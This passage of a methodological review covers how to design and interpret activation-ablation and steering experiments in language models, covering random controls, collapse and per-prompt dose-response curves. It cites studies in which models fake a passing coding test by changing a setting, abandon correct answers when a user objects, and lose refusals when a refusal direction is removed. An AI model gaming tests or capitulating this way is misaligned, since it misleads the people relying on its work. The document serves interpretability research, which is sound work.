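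Srivastav also removed the language component by setting it to its average over both languages. Doing this at early and middle layers left Qwen's Chinese responses unchanged, with 89% of characters still Chinese, but doing it at layer 24 reduced that share to 18%. In Llama, removal at the last layer reduced the share from 93% to 26%. Srivastav reports a strong shift towards English and concludes that these models fall back on English when the language signal is missing.

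That may be correct, but removal had its clearest effect at the same layers where adding vectors caused a breakdown. The repetition maps cover only added vectors. Repetition rates for the ablated responses would show whether the models had switched to fluent English.

### Random directions as a control

If any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, the concept direction doesn't explain that effect. Srivastav tested this by adding random vectors with the same length as the language vector. At layer 18 of Qwen, with a coefficient of 5, the language vector turned English responses into text with 99% Chinese characters, while the random vectors produced 3%. In the last layers of Llama, random vectors also changed part of the output's language. A random control at one layer therefore doesn't show that the effect is specific at another layer.

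A control that leaves the output unchanged is not very informative, because the intervention may have been too weak. *From Behavior to Mechanism* therefore also counted how many responses changed at all. The table shows these counts alongside the derailment results described earlier, for the two halves of the data with 50 test prompts each.

| Direction removed at all layers | Responses with changed wording | Derailed responses |
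|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 and 23 |
| Random | 42 and 44 | 19 and 23 |
| Fitted | 50 and 50 | 9 and 5 |

Removing a random direction reworded most responses but barely changed the number that derailed. Removing the fitted direction stopped 14 derailments and caused 2 in the first half, and stopped 18 and caused none in the second half. A general disturbance would probably have moved more responses both into and out of derailment.

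This control is still weaker than it looks. An activation's component along a random direction is usually tiny, so removing it barely changes the activation. In this model's 8,192-dimensional activation space, the typical cosine between a random direction and an activation is about 0.011. If the fitted direction had a cosine of 0.2, removing it would move the activation about 18 times as far.

*Centered Ablation* has the same problem. Removing a random direction at full strength caused no collapse in any of three models, including Gemma-2-9B. But the typical cosine of a random direction in Gemma-2-9B is about 0.017, compared with an average of 0.68 for the refusal direction on harmful requests, so the result doesn't show what a random disturbance of equal size would do.

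A matched control moves each activation the same distance in a random direction r, chosen at right angles to u:

h' = h − s(h·u)r

Even then, the two interventions have opposite effects on the activation's length. When the activation has a cosine of 0.68 with the concept direction, full removal shortens it by 27%, while the matched random change lengthens it by 21%. Rescaling both results to the original length, as Foo and Lee did after ablation in their audio models, removes this difference.

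### When random and learned directions act alike

Equal distance doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied vectors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For a small added vector, they show that the change in the total probability of a concept's words is approximately

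capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the vector's changes to the logits vary across tokens, with each token weighted by its current probability. Alignment is the correlation between a token's change in logit and whether it is one of the concept's words. Responsiveness depends only on the context and equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.01 when P is 0.0001 and 0.5 when P is 0.5.

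Random and learned vectors have the same responsiveness in a given context, so their effects are partly similar. As long as the text stayed mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that tokens gained went to the 2.5% of the vocabulary that was already most likely, and the pattern was much the same for both kinds of vector. Shafran and Geva also note that even random directions tend to promote a concept in text that already expresses it. Measuring only the probability of concept words may therefore fail to distinguish a learned direction from a random one on such prompts.

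The two kinds differ more in capacity. Difference-of-means vectors had 90.4% more capacity than random vectors of the same length, so a random vector would need to be nearly twice as long to disturb the output as much. Directions from linear probes had 37.6% more. These results come from adding vectors, not ablating them, but they suggest that a random control matched for distance will often disturb the model less than ablating the concept direction does.

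### Directions that failed validation

Another control is a direction estimated the same way as the concept direction but rejected because it separated the classes poorly. It comes from real activations, so it can overlap with the component those activations share and with other common patterns, which a random direction mostly misses.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used such a control to study models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They asked factual questions, pushed back with remarks such as "Are you certain about that?", and estimated a direction from the difference between replies that switched to a wrong answer and replies that kept the right one. The validation score was the direction's decodability on questions left out of the estimate. Foo and Lee used the same measure, on which 0.5 is chance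 and 1 is perfect. Aamir and Bin Adil set the passing score at 0.70 in advance.

They then removed the directions at every layer in three models.

| Model | Validation score | Switches before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

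Only the direction with the best validation score had a detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that their ablation doesn't reduce switching merely by disturbing the model, and that a direction's validation score predicts whether removing it has an effect.

The first row is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. Its interval includes −4.8, so removing the rejected direction could have had as large an effect as removing the good one. The rejected direction also came from a smaller model, so the comparison changes both the direction and the model. A rejected direction from another layer of Qwen2.5-7B would be a cleaner control. The Llama result is stronger evidence that a direction can narrowly pass validation yet have little effect when removed, because its interval excludes an effect as large as Qwen2.5-7B's.

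Ablation could also reduce switching by making the model's first answer wrong, which leaves no correct answer to switch from. To rule this out, Aamir and Bin Adil compared only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without ablation.

They also found broken text that ablation did not cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13.3% of responses fell into repetition, 94 with the direction removed and 94 without. The software they used to alter activations caused this, since other software running the same weights produced repetition in under 1% of cases. If they had compared ablated responses from the first program with ordinary responses from the second, they would have wrongly attributed nearly all of that repetition to ablation.

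### Tests on unrelated tasks

Standard tests of knowledge or reasoning, which researchers often use to check an ablated model for damage, can miss even severe damage. *Centered Ablation* tested Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The model scored 69.8% before ablation and 69.4% after the ablation that made half of its responses to harmful requests collapse.

One reason is that the score depends only on which of four answer letters has the highest logit, so ablation can reorder the rest of the vocabulary without affecting it. That doesn't explain why accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that require written solutions, also fell only from 84% to 83%. The more basic reason is probably the smaller dose. On harmless prompts, the collapse index averaged 0.56 instead of 1.03. A model that does well on unrelated tasks may therefore still be broken on the prompts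 where the experimenter measures the behaviour.

Open-ended answers can show changes that multiple-choice scores miss. Ablation substantially changed the wording of 88% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to harmless prompts, while its MMLU score rose slightly, from 56.4% to 57.1%. Different wording isn't necessarily worse, because under greedy decoding one changed token can change everything after it. A language model compared answers given with and without the edit for 24 combinations of model and method. Neither version led by more than 10 points in 23 of them, the exception being the affine edit of Gemma-2-9B.

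Tests on unrelated text are especially important at high strengths. At a strength of 3, ablating emotion directions corrected for the shared component removed 60% of the emotion's words from stories and lowered the share that a judge assigned to the emotion by 19 points. The same ablation rewrote 53% to 62% of the answers to unrelated prompts. Some of the effect on the stories may therefore come from general disruption.

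### When adding and removing push the same way

If a model uses a direction to control a behaviour, adding the direction and removing it should usually have opposite effects on that behaviour. When both have the same effect, the interventions may just be disrupting the model.

The post *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a possible example of this damage in Gemma-2-2B. The model had failed a coding task seven times and could fake a pass on its last attempt by changing a setting. The unaltered model did so in 26% of runs. Removing a single sparse-autoencoder feature associated with cheating raised the rate by about 25 percentage points, and so did injecting it. The post concludes that both changes disrupted the model's deliberation in general.

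A direction estimated from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions had a different effect. In another scenario, the model cheated in 65% of runs without intervention, 20% when the direction was subtracted and 72% when it was added. The post reports that the model still completed every run of a harmless control task.

This evidence is weak because the post covers one small model and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it. Two judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

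Half the difference between the changes from adding and subtracting a direction estimates the part of the effect that depends on the intervention's sign, and the average of the two changes estimates the part that doesn't. For the cheating feature, the sign-dependent part is 0 points and the other part is 25. For the authorisation direction, adding changed the rate by +7 points and subtracting changed it by −45, so the sign-dependent part is 26 points and the other part is −19.

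The −19 points do not necessarily indicate damage, because later layers can respond more strongly to one sign than to the other. Equal changes under both signs can also have a cause other than damage. If the model behaves honestly only when a feature is near its usual level, either raising or lowering that level could increase cheating while the text stays coherent. Collapse can also occur under either sign. Amplifying the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B at a strength of −1 made 31% of responses collapse, so experimenters comparing the two signs should report the collapse rate for each.

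## Designing a sweep that separates graded from all-or-nothing effects

To tell a graded effect from an all-or-nothing one, researchers have to track each prompt separately as ablation strength rises and collect several responses to it at every strength. An average over prompts can change gradually even if each prompt switches abruptly, because the switches can happen at different strengths.

Suppose a chat model with 32 layers answers factual questions correctly but nearly always abandons its answer when the user objects. Researchers have a direction for giving in, and they count a response as a success if the model keeps its correct answer. They want to know whether removing more of the direction makes success steadily more likely on each question, or whether the model switches from giving in to keeping its answer at a particular strength.

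### Separate prompts for each decision

The sweep needs separate sets of questions for estimating the direction, choosing the layers and strengths, and making the final measurements. Reusing questions exaggerates the effect. A direction estimated from a few dozen prompts partly reflects their wording, so removing it will usually change the responses to those prompts more than the responses to new ones. The setting that scores best out of many also tends to look better than it is, because its high score is partly due to chance.

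*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* studied how Qwen3-8B handles politically sensitive questions by testing every combination of 12 layers, five strengths and three kinds of direction, 180 conditions in all. It tested the chosen strength on eight prompts about Tiananmen Square, four of which had helped to select it. This overlap could have biased the result, but a repeat with separate prompts gave the same one.

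Aamir and Bin Adil used each question's identifier to calculate whether it went to estimation or testing, so the split stayed the same for every model and run. When prompts are scarce, researchers can estimate the direction on one half and test it on the other, then swap the halves, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* did for derailed responses.

### Layers crossed with strengths

Each set of layers needs its own range of strengths, because a set that looks unimportant at one strength may matter at another. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) shows this by varying the number of directions removed instead of the strength. The table gives refusal rates after removal in a narrow band of layers, with 100 prompts per condition in the Llama model.

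| Directions removed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 85% | 80% | 92% | 66% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen | 92% | 54% | 24% | 6% | 1% | 1% |

The two models look similar at 20 directions, but a comparison at five directions alone would have suggested that these layers hardly affect refusal in Llama and nearly control it in Qwen. The rise from 80% to 92% in Llama may be partly noise, since the 95% intervals (71% to 87% and 85% to 96%) overlap slightly.

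In the invented example, the researchers test layer 16 alone, layers 14 to 18 together, and all 32 layers. Because removals compound, using the same strength for each set would remove very different amounts in total. To halve a component that was present before the first removal, the researchers need a strength of 0.5 at one layer, about 0.13 at each of five layers, or about 0.02 at each of 32. They should therefore space the strengths for each set by the share of the component they expect to remain.

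Researchers should also measure how much of the component remains after a removal. Immediately afterward, it should equal (1 − s) times its previous value, which confirms that the software works. Its size at later layers shows how much those layers wrote back. If half of the component is missing after layer 16 but nearly all of it has returned by layer 20, a weak effect at a strength of 0.5 is little evidence of how the later layers would respond to half the usual component.

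Measuring the component also helps explain differences between prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help models judge statements true or false. They measured each neuron's activation on a scale from its normal value to its value on the opposite version of the same statement. Setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, put different prompts at different points on this scale, so the same ablation produced a range of doses. Similarly, two questions with components of 4 and 8 might both switch when the component falls to 2. They would then switch at strengths of 0.5 and 0.75, even though the later layers respond to the component in the same way.

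### A continuous readout beside judged responses

The researchers need a judge to decide whether each response keeps the correct answer, and a continuous measure to detect changes too small to alter the judge's decision. This measure could be the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a fixed wrong answer, both measured right after the user's objection. The difference is computed from a forward pass over fixed text, so sampling and earlier generated words can't make it jump.

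Errors by the judge can shift a measured threshold as well as make it look less sharp. *Look Before You Steer* searched for the smallest coefficient that raised refusal by 10 percentage points, using a keyword classifier that caught only 57.5% of refusals. According to the paper, its thresholds are therefore probably too high.

Every strength, including zero, should run in the same software at the same numerical precision. When Aamir and Bin Adil replaced 32-bit arithmetic with either of two 16-bit formats, 10% to 12% of their labels changed. Such changes are probably most common near a midpoint, where two answers are almost equally likely and a small rounding difference can change which one the model gives.

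### A coarse grid, then a fine one

A small pilot can find the range of strengths where responses change. It might test strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at layer 16, with five responses to each of 40 questions at each strength, for a total of 1,000 responses. If success rises mostly between 0.25 and 0.75, the main experiment can use strengths from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, plus 0 and 1. With 20 responses to each of 100 questions at each strength, the main experiment takes 18,000 responses for one set of layers.

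The sweep needs a fine grid of strengths because the useful range can be narrow. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article about making a model talk about the Eiffel Tower by adding a vector, reports that the best range of strengths is small, with the optimum at about half the size of a typical activation in the layer.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) also began with a coarse grid, in a study of choices in lottery and bargaining games. It then used a binary search, repeatedly halving the range of strengths that contains the target behaviour. This finds one strength efficiently but reveals little about the shape of the curve, and it can fail if the response rises and falls as strength increases.

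Such reversals do occur. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) added vectors for five traits to a mixture-of-experts model. For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse, while high strengths produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly collapsed. McKenzie and colleagues tested ten strengths centred on the typical threshold and found that self-correction was most common slightly below it, so testing only the lowest and highest strengths would have missed most of the effect.

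The most detailed guidance on grids comes from Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. Pinto added vectors, rather than removing directions, to make models refuse more or less often, and compared ordinary chat with an agent setting, in which the model receives tool descriptions and works over several turns. Pinto fitted a curve only if, in both settings, the grid had at least five strengths, spanned at least a fourfold range and included strengths on both sides of the midpoint.

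An earlier study of the same question tested 25 combinations of model, behaviour and layer at several strengths in both settings, and only one satisfied this rule. The hypothetical grid from 0.2 to 0.8 satisfies it for a midpoint of 0.5. For removal at all 32 layers, where the midpoint might be 0.02, an equivalent grid would run from about 0.01 to 0.04.

A sweep can still satisfy the rule without showing the curve's shape. In one of the 25 cases, Llama-3.1-8B refused 72% of requests at a strength of 4 and none at 8, 12, 16 or 32. The chat data had enough strengths over a wide enough range, but the whole change happened between 4 and 8. Pinto points out that one more strength outside that gap would have completed the grid in the agent setting without adding any information about the midpoint. A better rule for telling a graded effect from a jump would also require several strengths within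 the range where the refusal rate changes.

### A limit set by coherence

Researchers should use the pilot to set the highest strength in the sweep before anyone examines the main results. For each set of layers, they could choose the highest strength at which no more than 5% of pilot responses collapse. If they set the limit after seeing the main results, they may be tempted to keep damaging strengths that happen to support their conclusion.

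In *Centered Ablation*, a classifier judged 20.8% of Gemma-2-9B's responses harmful at a strength of 0.5 and 6.7% at 1.25, where most responses collapsed. Without the collapse rates, a reader might think that removing more of the refusal direction made the model more cautious.

Collapse can also create a false midpoint. When Pinto added a vector to make OLMo-2-7B refuse in the agent setting, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43. Only 23% of responses were coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The fitting program treated this fall as the main change and placed the midpoint at 37.1, where almost all responses were incoherent.

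The chat midpoint was 16.7, so the agent setting seemed to need 20.4 more units. Comparing the points where each curve reached one half gave the opposite result, with the agent setting needing 3.6 fewer units. A check Pinto had set in advance excluded this case from the main conclusions, and the paper doesn't treat the 3.6-unit figure as a correction.

The study removed incoherent responses before fitting the curves, which contributed to the error. At a strength of 43, none of the 200 chat responses remained, so the chat curve had no point at that strength. Two agent responses remained, but the program couldn't estimate the uncertainty of their average. It used the smallest uncertainty it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the greatest weight.

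Researchers can avoid this by recording success, failure and collapse as separate outcomes. They should also require a minimum number of coherent responses before including a point in the fit. Removing matched random directions at each strength shows whether an equally large disturbance would have produced the same curve.

### What repeated responses reveal

Suppose that the average success rate in the invented example is 50% at a strength of 0.5. At least three situations could produce this average:

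- Every question has a 50% chance of success.
- Success becomes gradually more likely on every question, but the midpoints differ. A fifth of the questions have each of the midpoints 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the chances of success at a strength of 0.5 are 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%.
- Half of the questions have switched and always succeed, while the other half always fail.

Twenty responses per question can distinguish these situations. If μ is the average success rate, V is the variance of the questions' true success rates and n is the number of responses per question, the expected variance of the observed rates is

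V + (μ(1 − μ) − V)/n

The first term comes from real differences between questions, and the second comes from chance in a limited number of responses. When every question has the same 50% chance of success, V is 0 and the formula gives 0.25/20 = 0.0125. When half of the questions always succeed and half always fail, V is 0.25 and the second term is 0.

| At an average success rate of 50% | Uniformly graded | Graded, different midpoints | Switches |
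|---|---|---|---|
| True variance between questions | 0 | 0.079 | 0.25 |
| Expected variance of observed rates | 0.0125 | 0.088 | 0.25 |
| Questions out of 100 with at most 2 or at least 18 successes | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Standard error of the average, in percentage points | 1.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

With one response per question, the expected variance would be 0.25 in all three situations, because every observed rate would be 0 or 1. Pinto used greedy decoding and one response per request at each strength. The resulting curves can show at which strengths the average refusal rate changed, but not whether the probability of refusing any individual request changed gradually. Repeating the runs wouldn't help, because greedy decoding would produce the same responses.

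A variance near 0.25 at one strength doesn't prove that ablation caused any switches, because the successful half might have succeeded without it. The researchers therefore have to compare the same questions across strengths, including zero.

Tracking individual prompts also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) removed a refusal direction from OLMo-3-Instruct, and the refusal rate unexpectedly rose from 62% to 78%. This 16-point rise was the net result of 33 requests changing from compliance to refusal and 17 changing the other way, so a single threshold for the whole set would describe neither group well.

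### Fitting a curve to each prompt

A logistic curve is a convenient model for a success rate that rises from 0 to 1:

success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − m)))

Here m is the midpoint and k is the steepness, as in the curve that Rahbar fitted across layers. With k = 10, the rate rises from 10% to 90% over 0.44 units of strength, and with k = 100, over about 0.04. If the rate starts above 0 or never reaches 1, the curve needs two more parameters for its lower and upper levels.

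Researchers should fit a separate midpoint for each prompt, because a single curve fitted to the average is shallower than the individual curves when their midpoints differ. In the invented set with five midpoints, every prompt has a steepness of 10, but the average curve has a steepness of only about 7. If every prompt instead switched abruptly, at thresholds spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average curve would have a steepness of about 11. That is almost the same as for a set of prompts that all respond gradually, with a steepness of 10 and a shared midpoint.

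Studies of other concepts have also kept separate curves for each item. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) added a vector that affects whether a model infers more than a sentence literally states, such as "not all" from "some". It tracked, for each item, how the model's preference changed with the vector's strength.

Twenty responses per strength give a rough estimate of a single prompt's success rate. If 10 responses succeed, the true rate probably lies between about 30% and 70%. That is enough to rule out a prompt that always succeeds or always fails at that strength, but not to locate the midpoint precisely. Fitting all prompts together, with each prompt's midpoint drawn from a common distribution, makes better use of the data.

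A curve can be steep even if the network contains no switch. If the model chooses between two answers and their log-odds change linearly with removal strength, the steepness k is the amount by which full removal changes those log-odds. A large but steady change can therefore look abrupt in the sampled answers. Steepness also depends on the sampling temperature. Because the logits are divided by the temperature before sampling, halving it doubles k without changing anything inside the network. The continuous readout can distinguish a switch from a steady change.

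### Comparing a curve with a step

A step model has one success rate below a threshold and another above it. Suppose that a question gives the following results.

| Ablation strength | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 20 responses | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |

A logistic curve with a midpoint of 0.5 and a steepness of 10 makes these counts more than 100 times as probable as the best step model does. The curve has two adjustable parameters and the step model has three, so the curve's better fit doesn't come from greater flexibility. The researchers can combine these comparisons across all the questions, or fit both models at some strengths and compare their predictions at the others.

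If the counts were 0, 0, 0, 20 and 20, the step model would fit perfectly. But a very steep logistic curve would fit just as well, because the researchers tested no strengths between 0.5 and 0.6. Allowing for sampling error, the steepness is probably at least 36, and they can't set an upper limit. They can conclude that most of the change happens within about 0.12 units of strength, but not that it is instantaneous. Testing more strengths between 0.5 and 0.6 could narrow the range further.

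Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later parts of a model respond in proportion when an important neuron is disturbed, or switch on abruptly. They fitted straight lines to the responses with the neuron at its normal value, at the midpoint between its values for the true and false versions, and at its value for the opposite version. If the midpoint counts as full removal, these settings correspond to ablation strengths of 0, 1 and 2. They then measured the response at two held-out strengths, 0.5 and 1.5.

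The lines predicted the new measurements with a median error of 9% of each unit's range of responses. A sudden switch would usually have produced larger errors, so the result supports a proportional response over that range. The readout was a difference in logits, which is more informative than a count of correct answers. But the lines describe averages over prompts, so they don't rule out switches on individual prompts. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit.

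### Tests for two peaks

If prompts switch abruptly between failure and success, their success rates should form two groups near 0 and 100%, with few in between. The dip test can check for this by measuring how far the rates are from the closest distribution with a single peak. Rates based on 20 responses per prompt can take only 21 values, so researchers should compare the result with simulations of graded prompts that use the same number of responses.

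The test works best near the average midpoint. If only 2% of prompts have switched, the second peak is easy to miss. Two peaks can also appear when two kinds of question each respond gradually. If easy questions had a midpoint of 0.3 and hard ones a midpoint of 0.7, most rates at a strength of 0.5 would be either high or low. Measuring the same questions at 0.3 and 0.7 would reveal their intermediate rates.

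Success rates don't show whether individual responses are all-or-nothing, so researchers can have a judge rate how firmly the model defends each answer, from 0 to 100, and check whether some ratings fall between the extremes.

### Why one strength can mislead a comparison

Researchers often compare two conditions, such as removal at two different layers, at the same strength. Pinto shows why this comparison can fail. An earlier study divided a vector's effect in the agent setting by its effect in chat. A ratio above 1 suggested that the agent setting amplified the effect, and a ratio below 1 suggested that the agent setting weakened the effect.

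In all five pairs of curves that Pinto scored this way, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For the vector that lowered refusal in OLMo-2-7B, the ratio went from 3.88 to 0.59, so the same model would count as an amplifier or a weakener depending on the strength chosen.

The ratio can also be near 1 even when the two curves differ. It was 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at a strength of 53, even though the agent setting raised Llama's midpoint from 4.8 to 5.9 and lowered Qwen's from 33.0 to 20.6. At a strength well above both midpoints, both curves are close to their upper level, so their ratio is close to 1 whichever curve changed first.

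Comparing midpoints avoids this problem, but midpoints depend on the type of curve fitted. Pinto tried five types of curve for each of five pairs. The direction of the shift never changed, but its size varied by a factor of up to 2.99. The type chosen before the experiment fitted best for only one of the five pairs. The estimated shift also depended on which strengths were included in the fit. For Llama, excluding strengths above the validity limit widened the 95% interval for the shift from [0.78, 1.27] to [−0.03, 1.59], which includes zero.

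The results are therefore better evidence about the direction of most shifts than about their size. Researchers running a removal sweep should report the tested strengths on either side of the midpoint as well as the fitted midpoint. If success is 20% at strength 0.4 and 80% at 0.5, any curve that passes close to both points reaches 50% between them. If the only measurements are at 0.25 and 0.75, the fitted midpoint could vary much more with the choice of curve.

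The midpoint also depends on the curve's upper level. Suppose success reaches 50% at full removal and is still rising. Full removal is the midpoint if the curve would level off at 100%, but if it would level off at 60%, the midpoint is the strength at which success reached 30%. When the data don't show the upper level, the strength at which success reaches a fixed rate, such as 30%, is easier to defend than a midpoint.

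### Thresholds beyond the tested range

Some prompts may not switch at any tested strength. Their thresholds are censored, meaning the experiment gives only a lower limit for them. Leaving these prompts out makes the typical threshold look too low.

Suppose that 40 questions switch between 0.4 and 0.6, 20 switch between 0.6 and 0.8, and 40 have not switched even at full removal. The average threshold of the 60 that switched is about 0.57. But the median over all 100 lies between 0.6 and 0.8, because the 40 that did not switch are counted as having higher thresholds. Methods from survival analysis, developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, can include these 40 questions without assigning them exact thresholds.

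*Look Before You Steer* measured thresholds for adding individual sparse-autoencoder features. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 features never reached the required effect. The median threshold of the other 54 was 5, but if the 46 are counted as having higher thresholds, the median over all 100 would be close to the highest measured threshold. The paper tested strengths of 3 and then 5, so a recorded threshold of 5 means only that the true value is above 3 and at most 5.

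In a removal experiment, a strength of 1 is a natural place to stop because it removes the component completely. Higher strengths reverse the component, so if the model's answer to a question first switches at 1.4, that threshold doesn't show that removing the concept was enough. Questions that already succeed without intervention have no threshold to find, and researchers should report them separately.

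### Resampling by prompt

Twenty responses to one question aren't independent evidence about questions in general. In the example with prompt-level switches, each question contributes only one distinct result, so the standard error of the average is 5.0 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 responses as independent would wrongly give 1.1 points.

A bootstrap by prompt accounts for this. The researchers draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the responses to each drawn question at every strength. They then refit the curves and record the midpoint and steepness. They repeat the whole procedure a few thousand times, and the spread of the midpoints and steepnesses gives the uncertainty in each. Aamir and Bin Adil resampled questions 2,000 times, and Pinto resampled requests 10,000 times.

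Some resamples may not reach the midpoint within the tested range. Dropping them would make the estimate look too certain, so researchers should report how many there were. In one of Pinto's additional checks, 12% of resamples did not reach the midpoint, and the study excluded that result because this exceeded its 10% limit.

This bootstrap holds the direction fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty in estimating that direction. Re-estimating it from another half of the data and repeating the sweep would show how much the curves depend on the estimate.

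The number of prompts should depend on the smallest effect that matters. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* calculated in advance that its sample could reliably detect a difference of 14 percentage points in refusal. It later found a 12-point difference compared with random directions (interval 6 to 19). It detected this effect, but a null result would not have ruled out one of similar size. Small screens can also produce false positives. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* first compared 46 models using eight prompts per condition and found widespread political differences, but most disappeared when it used 32.

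### Which conclusions each result permits

The table assumes that the measured component fell as intended and that matched random directions didn't produce the same pattern.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The average changes smoothly, with one response per prompt | The share of affected prompts grows with strength. Individual prompts could be graded or all-or-nothing. |
| Prompts have similar intermediate success rates that rise together | The probability of success is graded on individual prompts, and their midpoints are similar. |
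| Prompts have different intermediate rates, and each rises over several strengths | The probability of success is graded, but prompts differ in sensitivity. |
| Each prompt goes from near 0 to near 100% between neighbouring strengths, while the continuous readout changes steadily | Responses switch within that gap. The jump comes from sampling, generation or scoring, and gives no evidence of a switch inside the network. |
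| The continuous readout on single prompts stays flat, changes sharply and becomes flat again | The network responds abruptly, over a range no wider than the gap between the tested strengths on either side of the change. |
| Prompt rates fall near 0 or 100%, but the same prompts succeed at every strength, including zero | Prompts differ from the start. Removal has no visible effect on success. |
| Single responses receive either very low or very high scores, while prompt rates change gradually | Each response is all-or-nothing, but its probability is graded. |
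| The effect rises and then falls while responses remain coherent | No single midpoint describes the effect. Each part of the curve needs its own description. |
| The effect appears only as responses collapse | The experiment can't separate loss of the concept from general damage. |
| Many prompts remain unchanged at full removal | Their thresholds lie above 1 or don't exist. The typical threshold must include them as censored cases. |
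| Later layers restore most of the component | The curve describes the model's response to the intervention, including its recovery, and not its response to a lasting reduction. |
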